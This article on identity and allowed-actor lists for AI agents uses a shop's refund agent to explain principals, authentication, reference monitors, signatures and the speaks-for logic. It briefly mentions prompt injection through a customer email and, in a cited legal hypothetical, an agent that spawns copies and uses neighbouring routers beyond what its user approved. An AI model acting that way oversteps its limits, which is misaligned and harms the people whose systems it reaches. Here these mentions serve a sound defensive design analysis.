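# Identity and allowed-actor lists for AI agents

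## The basic parts: principals, lists, checks and keys

Access control is the part of computer security that covers who may do what to which resource. One of its simplest forms is an allowed-actor list, a rule that only the people or programs named in it may perform an action. Many systems now apply these lists to AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is usually an ordinary function or service, such as one that sends an email or queries a database, with a description that lets the model call it.

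*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, distinguishes agents from older software by when decisions are made. Traditional programs follow rules set in advance, while an agent acts on decisions its model makes as it runs. But the services an agent calls still deal with it as a client program like any other, and they have to identify it and work out what it may do.

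Security engineers use the word *principal* for anything that can hold a permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines it as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore "the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, an organization, a program or one running copy of a program. The principal set is all the principals that a rule allows to take an action, and an allowed-actor list is that set written down.

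### One refund, from message to log

Suppose a shop has an AI agent that can issue refunds, and the refund policy is `allowed_actors = {alice, refund-agent}`. Alice works on the support desk. She tells the agent that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken and asks it to refund the 40 euros.

The agent's program passes her message to the language model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name (`issue_refund`) and its arguments (order 1182, 40 euros). The program turns this text into a request and sends it towards the payment service. An enforcement layer, the component that allows or blocks requested actions, intercepts the request. It matches the attached name, `refund-agent`, to one of the two names on the list and forwards the request. The payment service refunds 40 euros to the customer's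 card, and the logging code adds a line with the time, the actor `refund-agent`, the tool, the order, the amount and the word "allowed".

Something attached that name between the model's output and the comparison, and the comparison can't be more reliable than that step. The name might come from a setting in the agent's own program, from a field that the model filled in, or from a separate service that checked a secret before confirming who the sender was. Whatever the enforcement layer relies on for the name is its *identity source*. (Whether the name stands for the model, the program around it or one running copy is a separate problem.) The log line contains only the agent's name, although Alice started the task and her name is also on the list.

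### The message that carries the request

Many agents send their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications with external tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP client on the agent's side sends requests, and an MCP server on the tool's side answers them. In the shop, the agent would reach the refund tool through such a server.

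The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made every request self-contained. A server must not infer who the client is from earlier requests on the same connection, so each request has to carry its own metadata. The announcement of that version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample call to a search tool. Two headers at the top give the method (`tools/call`) and the tool name (`search`), so that a gateway can route and authorize the request without parsing its body. Neither header identifies the sender, though the body includes a client name and version (`my-app`, 1.0).

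Comparing that field with the list would be a mistake. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the field as self-reported and unverified, intended for display, logging and debugging, and tells implementers not to rely on it for security decisions. The field is also optional. If the shop's enforcement layer reads the actor's name from it, any program that sends the string `refund-agent` passes the check.

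MCP has a separate authorization framework for requests sent over HTTP, which the specification recommends but does not require. Under the specification, programs that talk to a server through a local process should instead get credentials from their environment. South adds that the first design of MCP had no authentication. So a request's arrival over MCP is not, by itself, evidence that anyone established where it came from.

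### Four jobs that one line of policy runs together

The shop's one-line policy depends on four different jobs, and each can fail while the other three work.

*Identification* means attaching a name that picks out one principal. If a second Alice joins the warehouse and the staff system shortens both women's accounts to `alice`, the name on the refund list no longer picks out one person. The warehouse Alice can then issue refunds even if every later step works correctly.

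The next step is *authentication*, which establishes that the name is true of this particular request. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (Lampson, 2006) defines it as determining the source of a request. In the shop, authentication fails if a contractor's test script sends a request labeled `refund-agent` and the enforcement layer accepts the label without checking it. South points out that when an agent acts for a person, there are two things to authenticate: the agent's software, and the user together with her intent to give it this task.

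*Authorization* is the decision whether that principal may do what it requests. Suppose Alice moves to marketing in March and nobody takes her off the list. In June she signs in with her own password and refunds a friend's order. The system identifies her correctly but allows a refund she should no longer be able to make. A list of names alone also gives only coarse control over permissions. Lampson's slides for the same lectures set out rules that each specify a principal, an operation and an object. One rule lets Jones pay invoice 432 on account Q34. The shop's rule doesn't specify an order or an amount, so `refund-agent` may refund any order for any amount the payment service will accept.

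The remaining job, *audit*, is keeping a record that lets people later reconstruct what happened. The course notes in MIT's *architecting a secure system* treat it as a way to limit damage, because hosts often allow requests they shouldn't, and a log makes these mistakes easier to find and clean up. If the shop's agent issues a refund because of a sentence in a customer's email, the log line looks the same as the one for Alice's kettle, so nobody can tell from the log who prompted the refund.

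In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson describes authentication as answering "Who said that?" and authorization as deciding who may do which operations on an object. He does not list identification separately, but the distinction is useful with agents because a program's name is often just a string in a configuration file, and two programs can easily have the same one.

### The list as one column of a table

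The standard way to think about lists of this kind comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. He describes an access matrix, a table with a row for each "domain" (a context in which a program has certain powers, which for the shop's purposes is a principal) and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell contains the operations that the row's principal may perform on the column's object. For the shop, part of the matrix might look like this:

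| | Refund tool | Order records | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice | issue | read, write | read |
| refund-agent | issue | read | read |
| bob | | read | |

An *access-control list* is one column of the matrix, stored with the object it protects. The refund column has entries for alice and refund-agent but none for bob. The operation is always "issue", so the shop's `allowed_actors` leaves it out and lists only the names. A system can instead store each row with its principal, as a set of tickets (called capabilities) that the principal presents to request access. Real systems store columns or rows because most cells of the full matrix are empty.

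The matrix also determines who can change it. Under Lampson's rules, a principal with "owner" access to an object can add rights for anyone in that object's column. In the shop, whoever can edit the refund policy effectively controls refunds. An agent that can write to the policy file is an owner in this sense, even if the people who set it up meant it only to issue refunds.

A column doesn't identify the requester. In Lampson's account, the system does that. Before he reaches the matrix, he describes a bare system in which programs can only send each other messages. Each running program has a number, which the system adds to the front of every message the program sends. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender can't alter the first number, so the receiver can use it to recognize program 6389. Knowing the number doesn't help anyone else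 pass for that program, so it doesn't have to be secret like a password. Lampson's access-control lists rest on the same guarantee, since the requester can't make up the name or key that the check receives.

That guarantee is easy to give when one operating system runs every program and delivers every message. But the shop's agent, gateway and payment service may well run on machines owned by three different companies, with no shared system to attach the sender's number to each message. The client name in MCP is much like Lampson's first number, except that the sender supplies it.

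### The check itself

A correct list is no use if requests can get around the check. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a *reference monitor*, which validates every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. The report puts three requirements on any mechanism that implements the idea:

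- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The shop could miss any of these without noticing. If the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the policy file, it could tamper with the check. If the agent's program also holds the payment service's own password, the agent can call that service directly, bypassing the enforcement layer. Size also matters. A few lines of code that compare two strings are easy to test, but a check that uses a second language model to judge whether a refund looks legitimate is probably impossible to test completely.

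Anderson's example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Most of it ran in a mode that switched off the hardware's memory checks, so the checks did not cover every access. If the whole operating system were counted as the mechanism instead, the mechanism would have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

The reference monitor assumes that all users are positively identified at all times, and Anderson's report lists this identification among the matters the concept does not cover. A flawless monitor in front of the payment service would apply the shop's list to whatever name it received, even if that name was false.

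Current standards split the monitor's work between two components. In the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *policy decision point* evaluates the applicable policies to reach a decision, and the *policy enforcement point* carries out that decision in response to a request. In the shop, the gateway that holds up the refund is the enforcement point, and the code that looks for `refund-agent` in the list is the decision point. A small system may do both in one function. A large one often has many enforcement points that query one decision service. This keeps the policy in one place, but each gateway has to pass along the actor's name correctly. Neither definition includes verifying that name.

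Lampson also separates what he calls the guard from the object it protects, so that the guard can stay simple. The guard uses information that identifies the principal and information that states who may do what. Lampson adds that the object still has to work properly. A correct decision by the guard doesn't stop a faulty payment service from paying every refund twice.

### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

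When the sender and receiver share no operating system that can attach the sender's name to a message, cryptography is the usual substitute. Lampson observes that the only direct evidence available to an object is usually that some cryptographic key signed the request, while the policy is written in terms of people and teams. Three tools are common here, and they differ mainly in who can create a value and who can verify it.

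A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of some data. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and with a sound hash function it is not practical to find two inputs that share a hash. Anyone who has the data can compute or check its hash, so a hash shows whether data has changed only if the hash itself comes from somewhere safe. Otherwise, someone who intercepts the refund request and changes 40 euros to 400 can compute a new hash and send it with the altered request.

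A shared-key authentication code, usually an *HMAC*, closes that gap by mixing a secret key into the hashing. The agent computes a code from the key and the message and sends the message and code together. The gateway, which holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. An interceptor who changes the amount can't produce a matching code without the key. But anyone who can verify an HMAC can also create one. The gateway's operator can be confident that a refund request with a valid code came from a holder of the key, and therefore from the agent if the gateway didn't make it. An outside auditor has less reason to attribute the request to the agent, because the operator could have produced the same code.

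A *public-key signature* separates the ability to sign from the ability to verify. The signer has a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private one secret and hands out the public one. Creating a signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can verify it. If the agent signs its refund requests, the gateway, the payment service and the auditor can all check the signatures but can't forge them. A signature doesn't hide the message. Like an HMAC, it also stays valid if someone records the request and resends it, so the shop would need to include a serial number or a time limit in the signed text.

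Suppose the shop gives its agent a private key and the gateway verifies a signature on every refund. A valid signature shows that the private key signed exactly those bytes. To conclude that the signer is the `refund-agent` on the list, the shop also needs a trustworthy record that ties the key to that name, and reason to believe that nothing else can use the key. The same problem arises with a password, a network address or a line in a configuration file. In each case the enforcement layer has a piece of data and the policy has a name, and the list protects nothing unless the shop can reliably link the two.

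## What counts as one actor when the actor is an AI agent

Even a perfect link between a key and the name `refund-agent` doesn't settle what the name refers to. Suppose the shop rents its language model from an AI company, which rents the same model to thousands of other businesses. The shop has added its own instructions and tools. On a busy day, two copies of the agent's program run at once, and each handles dozens of conversations, each involving someone like Alice. The name on the refund list could refer to any of these.

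A *principal model* is a rule that defines what counts as one actor, which changes turn it into a different actor, and who is responsible for what it does. Staff lists rarely need to state this rule for people. Alice, for example, has one body, she is the same employee after a holiday or a change of department, and the law can hold her responsible for what she does. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, compares people with AI agents, which have no body, no legal standing and often no memory from one task to the next.

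There is no agreed rule yet for what counts as one AI agent. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper, asks whether the data that identify an agent should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

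### Why the software can't settle it

Otsuka and colleagues explain that an agent can't carry its own identity the way a person carries a fingerprint, because agents are *cloneable*. Anyone with access can copy a container image (a package with a program and everything it needs to run), a model checkpoint (a saved file of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training) or an API key (a secret string that a program sends to a service to get access). No cryptographic test can tell a copy from the original, because a copied file has the same hash and a copied key gives the same access.

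The shop also can't recognize its agent by what it does, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on two runs.

Companies run hundreds of identical copies of ordinary server programs without tracking which is which, and this is usually harmless because the copies all follow the same rules. Two copies of an AI agent can diverge as soon as they read different emails, and one of them may have read an instruction to refund everything. To tell the copies apart, a system has to rely on something outside them, such as the machine each one runs on or a secret issued to it after it started. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without binding it to hardware.

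### Six things the name could mean

People who write guidance on managing agents call the goal *traceable identity*, which means being able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. It lets a service check what it is dealing with, investigators attribute an action afterwards, and an operator step in when an agent malfunctions. So for each candidate it makes sense to ask which requests its entry on the list would admit, what would stop if the shop revoked that entry, and what investigators could prove from the log.

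The widest candidate is the model itself, meaning its weights. An entry for the model would admit every business that rents it, because deployments of the same weights share one identity at this level, even if they behave differently. Revoking the entry would shut out all of those businesses and any other agent in the shop that uses the model. That would be far too broad a response to one bad refund, though it might be right if the model had a dangerous flaw. The log could identify at most the model that produced the tool call, and even that is hard to establish. Developers often publish a *model card*, which describes a model's training data and intended uses, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee about which model is running.

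Adding the instructions and tools narrows the actor to one configuration. The shop could hash the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation) together with the list of tools, and put that hash on the refund list. The entry would admit any copy with that configuration, and revoking it would retire a faulty version everywhere. The log could show which instructions were in force. But if someone corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt, the hash changes and refunds stop. A malicious sentence in a customer's email can also redirect the agent without changing the hash. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap, called tool-set drift. If a tool server changes its descriptions, the agent may be able to do more without anyone in the shop deploying new code.

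Most people who write `refund-agent` on a list probably mean the *deployment*, the service the shop runs under that name across all its versions and copies. South expects companies to favor this approach in the near term, treating the agent like any other background service and adding fields to its identity token for the model, its provider and its version. The entry admits whatever the shop runs under that name, and revoking it stops refunds for everyone who uses the agent. The log can prove that the shop's refund service acted, and which version if the fields are there, but not which copy acted or for whom.

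A *running instance* is one process or container on one machine. Otsuka and colleagues call this workload identity, and it distinguishes one execution from another by details such as its host and cloud account. Revoking an instance stops one misbehaving copy while the others carry on. Instances make poor list entries, though, because they come and go, and one configuration may run as thousands of them at once. Recording the instance is more useful in the log, where it can prove that a particular process sent the refund request, but not what led the model to propose it.

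The shop could also treat each *session*, meaning one conversation or task, as an actor. An entry might cover the refund that Alice began at 10:02 and lapse when she closed the chat. Nobody can write such entries in advance, so a service has to create them as tasks begin. South describes one variant, in which the system derives the agent's identity from the user's own session. Revoking a session's entry stops only that task, and the log can link a refund to the conversation that led to it.

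But work doesn't always end with the session. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that delayed operations may continue after the approvals behind them have ended. A retry can also repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the payment service fails to reply at 10:02 and the agent tries again at midnight, the shop may pay the customer twice. It also needs a rule for whether the midnight retry still counts as Alice's task.

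Finally, the shop could treat the user as the only actor. The entry `alice` would admit anything that works through Alice's account, whether Alice herself or any of three agents. To stop one agent, the shop would have to lock her out as well. The log would record refunds under her name that she may never have seen.

### Four awkward cases

The candidates differ most clearly when something changes. The table shows whether, under each candidate, the shop is still dealing with the same actor.

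| What counts as the actor | Copied container | New model under the old name | Alice and Bob share the agent | Short-lived sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | same | new | same | same, if it uses the same model |
| Weights, instructions and tools | same | new | same | new, if its instructions or tools differ |
| Deployment | same | same | same | same |
| Running instance | new | same, unless the program restarts | same | new, if it runs as a separate process |
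| Session | new | same, until a new session starts | two actors | new, if it has its own session |
| User | same | same | two actors | same |

A shop might start a second copy of its agent for the Christmas rush, while a contractor takes a copy of the same container image home on a laptop. The shop wants its own copy to be able to issue refunds, but not the contractor's. If all copies count as the same actor and the image contains the credential, both can issue refunds. If every copy counts as a new actor, neither can until somebody adds it to the list. The shop therefore needs to check that a new instance belongs to the deployment, based on where it runs and who started it, before giving it a credential. The shop can then put the deployment on the list and identify the instance in the log.

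The model update is more a matter of judgment. Say the shop tested the agent on 200 old complaints in March, was happy with the results and put `refund-agent` on the list. In June the AI company replaces the model behind the name that the shop's program calls. The list entry still works, so the permission the shop gave to one model now applies to another that nobody there has tested. Surapani and colleagues include a change of prompt or model among the events that should trigger revocation. Otsuka and colleagues discuss a stricter design, which puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document so that any change to them invalidates the document.

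That design would suit a company that runs its own model. The shop never sees the weights of the model it rents, so it couldn't compute the hash, and every minor update would interrupt refunds. The shop would probably do better to keep the agent's name and suspend its permission after a material change until somebody has retested it. The shop would still rely on the AI company to announce changes and on its own staff to decide which ones are material.

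When two users share one agent, checking only the agent's name doesn't distinguish them. Suppose Alice and Bob share a refund agent, and Bob may read order records but not issue refunds. He asks the agent to refund his cousin's order. The request arrives under the name `refund-agent` and passes the check. Better authentication of the agent wouldn't help, because Alice and Bob are using the same weights, configuration, deployment and perhaps instance. Only the session or the user differs. But if the request carried only the user's name, the shop would lose track of which refunds the agent had made. The request therefore has to carry both names, in a form that the agent can't alter.

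A short-lived sub-agent is hard to fit into an allowed-actor list. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent to look at the customer's photo of the broken kettle, and the sub-agent runs for twenty seconds. If it counts as `refund-agent`, it can issue refunds, though it only needs to look at a photo. If it counts as a new actor, nobody could have listed it by name, because it didn't exist when the list was written. The shop would need a general rule that admits sub-agents with a small subset of their parent's permissions.

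Stopping the helper is harder than admitting it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after the agent that started it has changed its plan, so Alice might cancel the refund while a helper is still preparing it. Revoking the parent's entry stops the helper only if some component has recorded which agent started which. The helper's identity record also has to be kept after the helper is gone, or investigators will find names in the log that they can't trace to an agent. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an operator can withdraw an identity without deleting its history.

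No row of the table suits all four cases, largely because lists, revocation and logs need the actor defined more or less narrowly. A list needs a name that lasts, an operator in a hurry needs to stop one copy or one task, and an investigator needs as much detail as possible. Surapani and colleagues combine these levels in one identity record, which covers the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorized it, its tools, the scope of its permission, the period of validity and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions. In the kettle example, the record might contain copy 2 of the refund agent, the shop, Alice, the refund tool, a limit of 40 euros on order 1182 and an expiry time of 10:30. The record is only as reliable as whoever fills it in. If the agent's program reports its own version and user, the shop is relying on self-reported information, as it does with the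 client name in MCP.

### Counting keys instead of agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the same problem through law, where the question is whom to hold liable. In its example, set in 2030, a man's phone offers to speed up his internet connection, and he taps "Yes". An agent called Claude 6.1-Agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defense contractor's access points. The records contain the name of a Claude build that nobody will claim, and the small agents no longer exist. It is unclear whether to count the Claudes in this example as eighteen actors or one.

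Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity sorts the AI systems themselves into separate agents with stable goals, so that the law can penalize the right one. To illustrate why this sorting matters, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment never deters Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, punishing one is also useless, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Counting agents correctly would therefore require knowing their goals. Outsiders can only infer goals from behavior, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

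They avoid having to count agents by proposing a new legal entity, the *A-corp*, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. Whoever holds its owner key, a private signing key, can act for the company and issue tokens with narrower powers. In the example, Claude would hold that key and give each of its seventeen copies a token. Copy 1 may inspect the network settings but not change them, copy 5 may look into optimization services but not pay for them without permission, and copy 12 may authorize purchases of up to 100 dollars. A bank or supplier checks the token's signature and scope, and doesn't have to decide whether copy 12 is the same agent as copy 5, or the same agent as yesterday. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the owner key, and from there to the company and its owners. Responsibility depends on "key possession and delegation", not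 on whether the software has stayed the same.

The shop is already a company with owners, so it could borrow the part about keys without creating a new kind of legal entity. The scheme handles three of the four cases fairly well. A second container gets its own token, a new model doesn't change who owes the customer money, and the photo helper gets a token that covers only photos. The scheme doesn't help with Alice and Bob unless the token also names the user.

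A more serious difficulty is that a key is as easy to copy as a container, so possession of the key doesn't show which program used it. Arbel and colleagues accept a blunt rule that anything an AI system does under an A-corp's identity counts as the A-corp's own act, and the company can't plead that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. A court can then decide who pays even when the rule attributes the act to the wrong actor. That may be enough for compensating victims, though the owners' liability would normally stop at the value of their stake. The rule is much less useful to an engineer who needs to find the one copy that is sending bad refunds and switch it off.

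Thick identity also rests on the assumption that AI systems will respond to incentives much as firms do. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems in charge of an A-corp to guard its money and computing power, because they need both to achieve anything, and so to share control only with systems that have the same goals. They expect companies that get this wrong to go broke, and the survivors to behave, over time, like single coherent agents. An allowed-actor list does not depend on this assumption, since it needs only thin identity and some way to stop an individual copy.

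### Five layers of authority in one refund

With several principals behind each request, it helps to have a fixed place for each of them. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers, numbered from 0. In the kettle refund they look like this:

- Layer 0 is the human user or the person whose data is involved. Alice is here because she asked for the refund, and so is the customer whose order it concerns.
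- Layer 1 is the operator. The shop chose the model, wrote the policy and supplies the credentials.
- Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the agent that interprets the task, plans the steps and picks the tools. This is `refund-agent`.
- Layer 3 contains sub-agents, such as the helper that looks at the photo.
- Layer 4 contains the tools and services that carry out the work, including the payment service, the order database and the mailbox.

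These layers describe authority, which is different from the path that data takes. Surapani and colleagues draw a graph for each. One shows which principal gave authority to which other principal, and the other shows where each piece of content came from. The mailbox appears in both because the agent needs permission to read it and the messages inside may contain instructions from strangers. A customer's email that reads "refund all my orders" enters the system at layer 4 and carries no authority from Alice or the shop, but it can still influence what the model proposes. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a model's output as something for the authorization check to examine, never as the decision itself.

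The shop's policy, `allowed_actors = {alice, refund-agent}`, lists a layer 0 name alongside a layer 2 name, and either one is enough. So the agent may issue refunds even if neither Alice nor anyone else asked it to. The shop presumably meant that the agent may issue refunds only when an authorized person asks it to. That condition spans two layers, so a flat list of names can't express it.

Surapani and colleagues describe layer 0 as the source of legitimate authority, which doesn't quite fit the shop because Alice's power to approve refunds comes from the shop, one layer down, and the shop can take it away. The description is more natural when a private person sends an agent to manage her own calendar. Surapani and colleagues do allow authority to branch and merge rather than run straight from layer 0 to layer 4, and for an employee's agent it has to start with the operator.

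### When the agent borrows a person's account

Many people skip these distinctions and let the agent log in as them. In NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe giving agents personal and company credentials as a common pattern. They argue that it defeats a central purpose of identity management, which is to make someone accountable for each transaction. If Alice gives the refund agent her password, the log shows her name whether she or the agent issued the refund. If she issued it, she can plausibly deny doing so, and if the agent issued it, she can't prove that she didn't. The shop has lost *non-repudiation*, meaning evidence strong enough that the person responsible can't credibly deny the act. Fisher and Galluzzo consider this loss especially serious for financial transactions and health information.

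Running an agent on Alice's computer, under her user account, has much the same effect without anyone sharing a password. The agent can impersonate her and has broad access to whatever she can reach. The shop will find it hard to keep a central register of such agents. This setup also encourages people to leave long-lived credentials in local files. Fisher and Galluzzo want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it.

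The argument for letting an agent use an existing account is convenience, and Fisher and Galluzzo concede much of it. The agent is quick to set up and can help with code, spreadsheets and documents straight away, and many developers prefer to work locally. Consumers are in a harder position than companies. A retailer has little control over the identity of an agent that a customer sends to its website, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Work on credentials that would link an agent to its user's identity is at an early stage. People will keep sharing credentials until, as Fisher and Galluzzo put it, the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

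Organizations seem to favor convenience so far. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Stricter rules could make this worse. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavyweight governance drives people to create agents in secret, and the services those agents call may then receive only a generic key that nobody can trace to an owner. If the shop takes two weeks to approve each new agent, it will probably end up with a worse log than if registration took five minutes.

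The usefulness of a separate identity also depends on the agent's job. It may add little if the agent tidies Alice's spreadsheets while she watches. It matters more if the agent issues refunds, and the shop can set one up while keeping most of the convenience. The shop can leave the agent on Alice's laptop, confine it to a sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the machine) and give it an account called `alice-refund-agent` that can use only the refund tool. The shop could then shut the agent off without locking Alice out, and the agent's refunds would be logged separately from hers.

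## How an allowed-actor list is checked and what the check takes on trust

By the time the enforcement layer looks at its list, something else has already turned the evidence about the sender into a name. What remains is a one-line test. Let A be the principal set, which for the shop is {alice, refund-agent}. Let r be a request and id(r) the name that the identity source attaches to it. With ∈ meaning "is a member of", the rule is:

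**allow r if and only if id(r) ∈ A**

The shop cares whether the principal that really made the request, src(r), is in A, but the rule uses id(r) instead. If id(r) = src(r) for every request, the check admits exactly the principals on the list. If they differ, the check can admit a principal that isn't on the list or refuse one that is. A contractor's script that arrives as `refund-agent` gets its refund, and the real agent gets a refusal if a badly configured gateway relabels it `gateway-01`.

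The enforcement layer receives id(r) but not src(r), so it can't test whether the two are equal and has to assume they are.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

A wrong decision can come from the list, the name or the comparison.

The list is wrong when A contains someone the shop no longer means to admit, such as Alice after her move to marketing, or omits someone it does mean to admit. The name is wrong when id(r) differs from src(r), as with the contractor's script. The comparison is wrong when the code tests membership incorrectly. For example, if the list is stored as one piece of text, `alice,refund-agent`, and the code checks whether the requester's name occurs anywhere in it, then `alice` passes, but so do `agent` and `ali`. In most programming languages the empty string passes too, so a request with no name can issue refunds. Patterns cause a milder version of this problem.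 The entry `refund-*` admits `refund-agent`, but it will also admit `refund-test` if somebody creates that name next month.

A manager who knows the staff can spot a wrong member by reading the list, and a tester can expose a bad comparison by sending invented names. Neither method reveals a wrong id(r), because the list and the code are both correct and the log shows the expected `refund-agent` and "allowed".

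### When the requester can choose the name

If id(r) comes from a field that the sender fills in, like the client name in MCP, anyone who knows an identity in A can pass the check by sending it.

The name works as a password here, and a very bad one. It appears in logs, error messages and configuration files, and every sender can use the same name. Shortening the list barely helps, because only an empty list would keep the attacker out. If the shop removes `refund-agent` after an incident, the attacker can send `alice` instead.

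Most systems fall somewhere between this and a perfect identity source. Let N(x) be the set of names that x can get attached to its requests. Then x can pass the check whenever N(x) and A share at least one name. For an honest user of a sound system, N(x) contains only her own name. If a thief copies the agent's key, his set also includes `refund-agent`. For an administrator who can issue new credentials, N(x) may include every name in the company. To learn who can issue refunds, the shop would have to work out N(x) for everyone with access to a credential or to the identity source, which takes much longer than reading the two names in the policy file.

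### From "the key says" to "the agent says"

In the early 1990s, a group that included researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation worked out a logic for the missing step between evidence and name. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents the logic and a system built on it. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues) covers the mathematics more fully.

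The logic starts from the observation that neither Alice nor her agent ever reaches the gateway directly. What reaches it is a message on some channel, such as a wire, a network address or a cryptographic key. The logic treats channels as principals in their own right, alongside people and programs, and it needs two main pieces of notation:

- *P says s* means that the system may proceed as though principal P had made the statement s.
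- *P ⇒ Q*, read "P speaks for Q", means that whenever P says something, the system may conclude that Q says it too.

Lampson and colleagues treat a request as a statement that can be true or false. For example, they interpret "read file foo" as "it would be a good thing to read file foo".

An allowed-actor list can also be translated into logic. Abadi and colleagues write *P controls s* to mean "if P says s, then s", which expresses trust in P about s. An access-control list for s is a list of such assertions. The shop's policy becomes "alice controls refund" and "refund-agent controls refund".

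Now let K be the public key that the shop associates with its agent. The gateway receives a signed request to refund order 1182, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. K says "refund order 1182". The gateway has verified the signature with K.
2. K ⇒ refund-agent. This is a premise for now.
3. So refund-agent says "refund order 1182", by the definition of "speaks for".
4. refund-agent controls "refund order 1182". This is the entry on the list.
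5. So the gateway should refund order 1182.

Line 1 comes from cryptography, line 4 comes from the policy file, and lines 3 and 5 follow mechanically from the lines before them. Line 2 plays the same role that id(r) = src(r) played earlier. A thief who copies the private key can produce line 1 himself. Line 2 is still on file, so the remaining lines still follow, and the gateway reaches a false conclusion through valid steps.

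According to Lampson and colleagues, a public key speaks for whoever knows the matching private key, while a shared key speaks for the whole set of principals that know it. If ten agents use one API key, the gateway can state in line 2 only that K speaks for the ten as a group. Line 3 then establishes only that one of the ten asked for a refund. An entry for `refund-agent` alone doesn't justify line 5, though a system that maps the shared key to that name will pay the refund anyway.

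The logic also doesn't treat a name inside a message as proof that the named person made the request. Suppose the agent's signed request includes the words "requested by alice". The gateway can derive that refund-agent says that alice says "refund". It can't derive that alice says "refund", because, as Lampson and colleagues note, a principal that quotes another could be mistaken or lying. For that, the gateway needs a message on some channel that speaks for Alice. Unlike the shop's flat list, the logic can express a rule that requires both of them, written *alice ∧ refund-agent*, but each half of that rule needs its own version of line 2.

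Wobber, Abadi and colleagues (1994), in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, describe an operating system component that checks credentials by the formal rules of such a logic. They report that the component was efficient enough to support a substantial number of users.

### The premise that nobody can derive

The gateway can derive line 2 if it accepts something else. Suppose the shop has a *certification authority* (CA), a service that signs statements linking keys to names. Its own key is Kca, and it issues a certificate for the agent:

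**Kca says (K ⇒ refund-agent)**

Lampson and colleagues base their authentication methods on what they call the handoff rule. If P′ speaks for P, and P′ says that Q speaks for P, then Q does speak for P. With Kca as P′, refund-agent as P and K as Q, the conclusion is line 2.

But the rule works only if Kca already speaks for refund-agent. In the simplest system that Lampson and colleagues describe, this comes from two starting beliefs:

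- Kca ⇒ CA, meaning that this key really is the authority's.
- CA ⇒ every named principal, meaning that the authority may speak for anyone on the list.

**The enforcement layer has to accept these two assumptions because it can't derive them from the requests it receives.** Another certificate could vouch for Kca, but it would have to be signed with some other key, and the gateway would need a reason to trust that key too. The chain ends at the *trust root*, a key that somebody installs in the gateway's configuration and marks as trusted.

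Lampson and colleagues let one authority speak for everybody. They admit this may seem too strong, but point out that an authority trusted to vouch for Alice's keys can always vouch for a key it controls and then send messages as Alice. It has this power whether or not anyone writes it down. In the shop, whoever can sign with Kca can pass as any name on any list that relies on that key.

A large system can divide this power among a tree of authorities. In one example, a user named Burrows at Digital wants to authenticate Clark at MIT. Burrows starts with only his own name and key, then follows certificates up to the common root of the tree and down to Clark. He has to trust every authority along that path.

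The handoff rule would let any member of a listed group add others to it. The logic represents membership with the same arrow as "speaks for", so if Alice belongs to `support-desk`, then alice ⇒ support-desk. If she then announced that her cousin speaks for support-desk, the system would have to accept this. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that the general axiom behind the rule is too powerful for groups, and prefer to assume only some instances of it. An organization that lists a group should therefore decide separately who may add members.

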